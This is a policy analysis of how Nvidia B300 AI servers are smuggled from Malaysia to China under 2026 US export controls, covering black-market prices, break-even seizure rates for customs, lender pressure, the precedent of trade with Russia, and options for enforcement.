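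Stan (2026), in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, reports that thousands of B300s, one of Nvidia's most advanced GPUs, were offered for resale soon after the new rule. Two people said the chips had been destined for operators that rent to Chinese customers. The president of GPU Mart, a marketplace for AI hardware, said the surge in offers came directly from the rule.

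Rental prices also suggest that the rule has reduced Chinese access. They rose by nearly 10% in China after mid-November, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026). In the United States, the price of a B300 fell from US$7.72 an hour in October to US$7.19 in late November. If rising world demand had caused the Chinese increase, American prices would probably have risen too. But the data cover only about two weeks, and operators with existing Chinese customers have until February to get licences, so much of the rule's effect may not have appeared yet.

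Supplier checks can fail when insiders help the buyer. *倒卖B300* (2026), an investigation of the black market by the Chinese business magazine 财经杂志, reports that prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people in August 2026 over exports of Super Micro servers to China. Buyers had to get onto Nvidia's approved list and state the end use, and orders of eight or more servers required a site inspection. Prosecutors allege that the buyer passed these checks with help from managers at Nvidia's and Super Micro's Taiwanese offices, and that another company provided the money.

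Licences for new shipments also come too late for machines already in Malaysia, and the rule gives some of their owners a stronger reason to sell. At US$7.19 per chip per hour, an eight-chip B300 server that was never idle would earn about US$504,000 a year before electricity. The same server reportedly sells for US$3 million on China's black market, about six years of that rent. An operator that has lost its Chinese customer may have loan payments to make and no income from the machine. A lawful sale in Malaysia or China would usually need a US licence, so an owner in financial trouble might turn to a smuggler.

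### How many cargoes customs would have to stop

A smuggler who sends many cargoes can treat seizures as a business cost. Let *m* be the markup, meaning the profit on a delivered cargo as a share of what it cost, and *p* the share of cargoes that officers seize. A delivered cargo earns *m* times its cost and a seized one loses the whole cost, so the smuggler breaks even when:

(1 − p) × m = p, which gives p = m / (1 + m)

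At a markup of 50%, customs would have to stop one cargo in three to make smuggling unprofitable. If each seizure also brings a fine of *f* times the cargo's cost, the break-even rate falls to:

p = m / (1 + m + f)

The reported markups are much higher than 50%. 财经杂志 puts the factory price of a B300 server in the United States at about US$550,000 and reports several prices in Shenzhen during 2026. The table converts the Shenzhen prices to dollars at the magazine's rate of about 6.71 yuan to the dollar, and also includes the US$3 million reported in December. The last column assumes a cargo cost of RM49.5 million, which was the value of the servers seized at the airport in October, and a fine of RM20 million, Malaysia's maximum for a company.

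| Price in China, 2026 | US dollars | Markup | Break-even seizure rate | With maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April, for immediate sale | 0.82–1.04 million | 49–90% | 33–47% | 26–39% |
| Early August, for later delivery | 1.35 million | 145% | 59% | 51% |
| 8 September, for later delivery | 1.53 million | 179% | 64% | 56% |
| September, for immediate sale | 2.24 million | 306% | 75% | 69% |
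| 10 October, for immediate sale | 2.53 million | 361% | 78% | 72% |
| Early December | 3.00 million | 445% | 82% | 76% |

These rates are probably too high, because the factory price leaves out freight, tax and payments to middlemen. If those costs doubled the smuggler's outlay to US$1.1 million, the break-even rate in December would be 63% without a fine. The US$3 million may also be an asking price at which few servers sell, since a Shenzhen reseller said B300s had long been out of stock.

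Malaysia's interception rate is probably far below even the lowest in the table. Customs seized servers worth about US$25 million at the airport in June and October 2026. If all of the US$3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025 was smuggling, and the trade continued at the same pace, customs stopped about 1.5% of the flow. If only a tenth of the gap was smuggling, customs stopped about 14%. To stop a third under the first assumption, customs would have to seize about US$800 million of servers a year.

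Raising the fine would not close the gap, because a shell company would not pay a fine large enough to do so. For a cargo that sells at double its cost, the fine would have to be eight times that cost to bring the break-even rate down to 10%. At December's price, it would have to be 39 times the cost.

Inspections can still deter people who cannot spread their risk over many cargoes. One broker the magazine interviewed was in debt, had been to prison for smuggling animals and feared going back. A seizure could also prevent many later shipments if customs gives the serial numbers to Nvidia or the server maker, which can then identify the first buyer and stop supplying it. Malaysian customs has not said whether it has shared the serial numbers of the servers it seized.

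Controls that make chips scarcer in China also raise the reward for smuggling. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reported in June that the price of five-year-old A100 servers had tripled to as much as US$82,000. Higher prices let smugglers pay more bribes and absorb the loss of more cargoes. But a Chinese company with a fixed budget can then buy fewer chips, so a policy meant to slow China's AI development may partly succeed even if most smuggled cargoes arrive.

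Chinese buyers also cannot count on delivery. The magazine described a September contract that set a penalty of 30% of the price if the seller gave the buyer's server to someone else. A broker explained that this was too little, because a seller who had agreed to 7 million yuan might find that the server was worth 13 million on arrival. He could pay the 2.1 million yuan penalty, sell to someone else and still make 3.9 million more than by honouring the contract. This risk would make it hard for a Chinese AI company to plan a large cluster around smuggled servers.

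### Pressure from lenders and investors

An established company risks losing loans, customers and investors, on top of the cargo and a fine. YTL Power, whose group includes a data-centre business that leased space to Megaspeed, lost RM5.5 billion, about an eighth of its market value, in the week of 10 November, according to Teoh. That is 275 times the maximum company fine. Investors were reacting to YTL Power's possible dependence on Megaspeed, not to any charge against YTL Power, and share prices can recover. But the fall gave other data-centre landlords a reason to check who their tenants were.

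DayOne had a similar reason to act when it moved to end Speedmatrix's 18-megawatt lease. According to Malaysiakini, it was considering a US share listing. No court ordered the move. DayOne began telling lenders about it on 24 November, the same day the Malaysian government advised operators to drop the blacklisted companies. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that MITI had Malaysia's investment agency pass on that advice. The timing makes it hard to separate the effects of private and government pressure, but both followed the US blacklisting.

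Bankers told Teoh in mid-November that about half of Malaysia's data-centre financing deals had stopped, and they expected delays of up to six months. One said that "the moment the US launches a probe on you, no lender will touch you". Lenders may now ask for a US licence before releasing money to buy chips, according to *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. A lawyer told Reuters that data centres may also ask customers to identify the users of their computing capacity and report changes of ownership. Lenders and data centres could then obtain information that the government lacks.

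Banks have become more selective about data centre loans but have not stopped making them. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) says Bloomberg identified four Asian loans worth US$7.8 billion that faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders, but reported no cancellations. AsiaOne notes that Asia-Pacific borrowers raised US$36.9 billion for data centres in 2026 through 2 December, 45% more than in 2025. They raised most of that money before the rule, so the total is weak evidence of the rule's effect.

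Malaysia's data-centre boom had already slowed before November. Approved data-centre investment was RM95.8 billion in the first half of 2026 and RM123.5 billion in the first nine months. Approvals therefore fell from an average of RM48 billion a quarter in the first half to about RM28 billion in the third quarter. Approvals vary widely from quarter to quarter, and the two totals may define data-centre projects slightly differently, but it would be wrong to blame the US rule for the whole slowdown.

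This pressure has little effect on a trading company that buys a few servers with cash and closes after the sale, because it has no bank watching its tenants and no share price to protect. Chinese lenders may also care less about US approval. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026), an economist's analysis of the rule, reports that 15 Chinese banks pledged US$18.9 billion, or 64%, of a loan to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reportedly for data centres in South-East Asia. Even those banks would worry about a data centre that could not get chips, but they would have less reason to ask who used the chips it already had.

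Lenders can also be too cautious. Loan syndication has stalled for Zankore, an Indonesian cloud company that signed a loan facility of up to US$3.1 billion in September, AsiaOne reported. Nvidia is helping to develop the company, but Zankore's lenders want to know whether the chips can legally go to Indonesia and what happens if a licence is late or refused. A small Malaysian cloud company without such backers could lose its financing even if it has no Chinese customers.

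### What happened with Russia

Exports of Western technology to Russia after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022 show how trade can move through countries that do not enforce foreign controls.

| Hub | Goods exported | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Advanced chips to Russia | US$12,000 in 2021 | US$3.7 million in 2022 |
| United Arab Emirates | Microchips to Russia | US$1.6 million in 2021 | US$24.3 million in 2022 |
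| Turkey | 45 priority goods to Russia and five nearby countries | US$28 million on average, 2015–21 | US$158 million, January to September 2023 |

The Kazakh figures come from Bloomberg, the Turkish ones from the Financial Times, and the Emirati ones from the Free Russia Foundation, a group opposed to the Russian government. Hong Kong was a much larger route. The Committee for Freedom in Hong Kong Foundation, a campaign group, found that Hong Kong sent Russia about US$750 million of priority goods from August to December 2023 alone.

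In December 2023 the United States threatened to penalise foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military suppliers. Turkey's exports of all goods to Russia fell by about a third in the first quarter of 2024. China's direct exports of priority goods to Russia fell from more than US$600 million in December 2023 to about US$300 million in March 2024, according to research at the Carnegie Endowment. The December figure was a peak, so comparing it with March probably exaggerates the effect of the threat. A US official later said that shipments through Hong Kong had fallen 28% between January and May.

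Hong Kong is the closest test of whether export controls work without local enforcement, because its government says it does not enforce other countries' unilateral sanctions. Pressure on banks and companies appears to have reduced the trade there by about a quarter but did not stop it. The Kyiv School of Economics found that Russia's imports of goods used on the battlefield were only about 10% lower in the first ten months of 2023 than before the sanctions, even though the EU and the United States had repeatedly tightened their controls by then.

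Controls at the source should work better for AI chips than for the chips used in Russian weapons. Russian arms factories can use cheap chips that distributors worldwide sell by the million, whereas only a handful of companies make AI servers, and they record the serial numbers. But that advantage weakens each time a server changes hands, and the profit on one smuggled B300 server could pay for considerable effort to hide it.

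### Whether the routes will move

The public evidence does not show that AI-chip smugglers have moved from Malaysia to Thailand or Indonesia. In the Janford case, US prosecutors allege that chips travelled through both Malaysia and Thailand by late 2024, before Malaysia required a permit. Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary was also importing Nvidia hardware from 2024. China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) reports that a White House adviser said the Chinese company Moonshot AI had gained access to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand. That shows a second location, but not that Malaysian enforcement pushed the business there. The permit rule also did not drive smugglers out of Kuala Lumpur, since both airport seizures came about a year or more after it began.

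Japan may be a more attractive alternative because the November rule does not require a licence for ordinary shipments there. One broker told 财经杂志 that he had arranged to move a B300 server from Japan to China in March 2026 and another in April. In the Keelung case, prosecutors allege that the group set up a Japanese company as a staging post. Both cases predate the rule, so smugglers could avoid the five listed countries by using an existing route.

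Rented computing can also move to another country. PaleBlueDot has been seeking about US$600 million for a site in South Korea to serve Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform, according to AsiaOne. The licence rule for large Chinese customers applies worldwide, so moving to South Korea does not avoid it, and lenders have asked whether the project needs a licence. The move does avoid the separate licence requirement for new chips sent to Malaysia.

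Monthly figures for Taiwanese exports of servers and GPU boards to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Japan and South Korea would give an early sign that diversion was moving from Malaysia to other countries. If shipments to Malaysia fell in December and January while shipments to Japan rose by a similar amount, investigators would have reason to examine the new Japanese buyers. Some of the shift would come from honest companies that built their data centres elsewhere.

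### What Malaysia wants

Much of the burden of enforcement falls on Malaysia, which would have to pay inspectors, delay cargo and offend some Chinese investors, while the United States gets most of the intended security benefit. Mustaffa reports that American investors accounted for about RM60 billion of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, and Chinese and Singaporean investors for about RM38 billion each. Garcia Herrero estimates that more than 45% of Malaysia's data-centre capacity has Chinese owners or tenants. Malaysia therefore has good reasons to keep both American and Chinese companies.

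Officials have acted more readily when a company is named than on general suspicion. On 10 November, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said Speedmatrix was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority", according to Teoh. Two weeks later, after the US blacklisted the company, his ministry had operators told not to serve it. MITI also said Malaysia would not let others use it to circumvent export controls. A request that includes names and serial numbers seems more likely to produce action than another appeal for vigilance.

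Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would accept a US condition that chips made there by American companies be exported only to the United States, according to The Straits Times. But he would not agree to stop companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. He said Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries.

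The condition he described differs from the November rule, which controls advanced chips going to Malaysia but does not require American plants there to sell only to the United States. He may have been referring to terms still under negotiation. Taken literally, the condition could badly damage Penang. In the first seven months of 2026, Malaysia's exports of all goods to the United States equalled 37% of its total electronics exports, so at least 63% of its electronics exports went elsewhere, some of them from American-owned plants.

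Anwar's refusal to restrict Chinese investors does little to weaken US export licensing. A Chinese company can buy land in Johor and build a data centre, but its suppliers still need a US licence to send it AI chips. It could matter more for inspections and prosecutions, which depend on Malaysia's willingness to treat Chinese-owned companies as suspects when the evidence warrants it, something Anwar has not ruled out.

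On 6 December he called the restrictions "quite worrying" and said Malaysia was still negotiating, according to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026). He had spoken with Singapore's prime minister and wanted ASEAN, the South-East Asian regional bloc, to take a common position. Sharing cargo records and requiring the same permits would make it harder for smugglers to switch between countries, but an agreement only to seek looser US rules would not improve enforcement.

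### The policy choices

Licensing at the source has the best evidence so far. It works through companies the US government can regulate, and Nvidia's reported shipment halt took days, whereas Malaysia has spent more than a year considering whether to put AI chips on its permit list. Licensing burdens honest buyers as well as suspicious ones, so BIS needs to decide quickly on applications from operators with known customers. US officials could also offer faster decisions for Malaysian sites that allow inspections and keep serial-number records, which would give operators a reason to cooperate even if the two governments disagree on policy.

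Building enforcement capacity in Malaysia is the best way to deal with chips already there. Hiring 100 extra cargo inspectors, at an assumed US$30,000 each, would cost US$3 million a year, the reported price of one B300 server in China. They could start with AI servers leaving through free zones, especially those without a MITI form. The main difficulty is keeping inspectors honest and willing to act, because a smuggler who makes US$2 million on one server can offer an inspector many years' pay. Outside money for training and equipment would help only if Malaysian leaders wanted the searches.

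A location check built into the chip would cost Malaysia little and would keep working after a server changed hands. It could alert Nvidia to a missing machine before an inspector's next visit, but it would not recover the chip. If the owner had already closed the company, Nvidia could only refuse it new chips, and someone in Malaysia would still have to find out where the server went. The check would also not detect remote access. It is most useful for directing a small number of inspectors to the right buildings.

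One argument for loosening controls is that legal sales would reduce smugglers' profits. Washington now allows some sales to China of the H200, an older and slower chip, in return for 25% of the proceeds, according to China Money Network. If it allowed the B300 on the same terms and the seller passed on the full cost, a server would cost about US$733,000. Few Chinese companies would then pay a smuggler more, so the markup could hardly exceed 33%, and customs would need to stop only one cargo in four to make smuggling unprofitable. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also argues that controls encourage China to develop its own competing chips. 方 reports that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun moving their 2027 hardware budgets to Chinese products.

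But loosening the controls would give China the computing power they are meant to deny it. Garcia Herrero cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented foreign chips supply 23% of China's computing power in 2026. About two-thirds of China's overseas rental demand is in South-East Asia, so the region would supply roughly 15% of China's computing power. She also says two leading Chinese chips perform 55% to 75% below Nvidia's H100, which is a generation behind the B300. If these figures are right, Chinese companies could not quickly replace the computing power they lost.

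The choice therefore depends on how much a delay to Chinese AI is worth to the United States and how long Washington will keep the rule. A US–China trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and the two governments could change the controls in a new deal. That possibility gives Malaysia a reason to put off hiring inspectors or turning away Chinese tenants. It would be easier to persuade Malaysia to build a permanent inspection service if the service also caught other contraband in the free zones, since it would still be useful if the chip rules changed.
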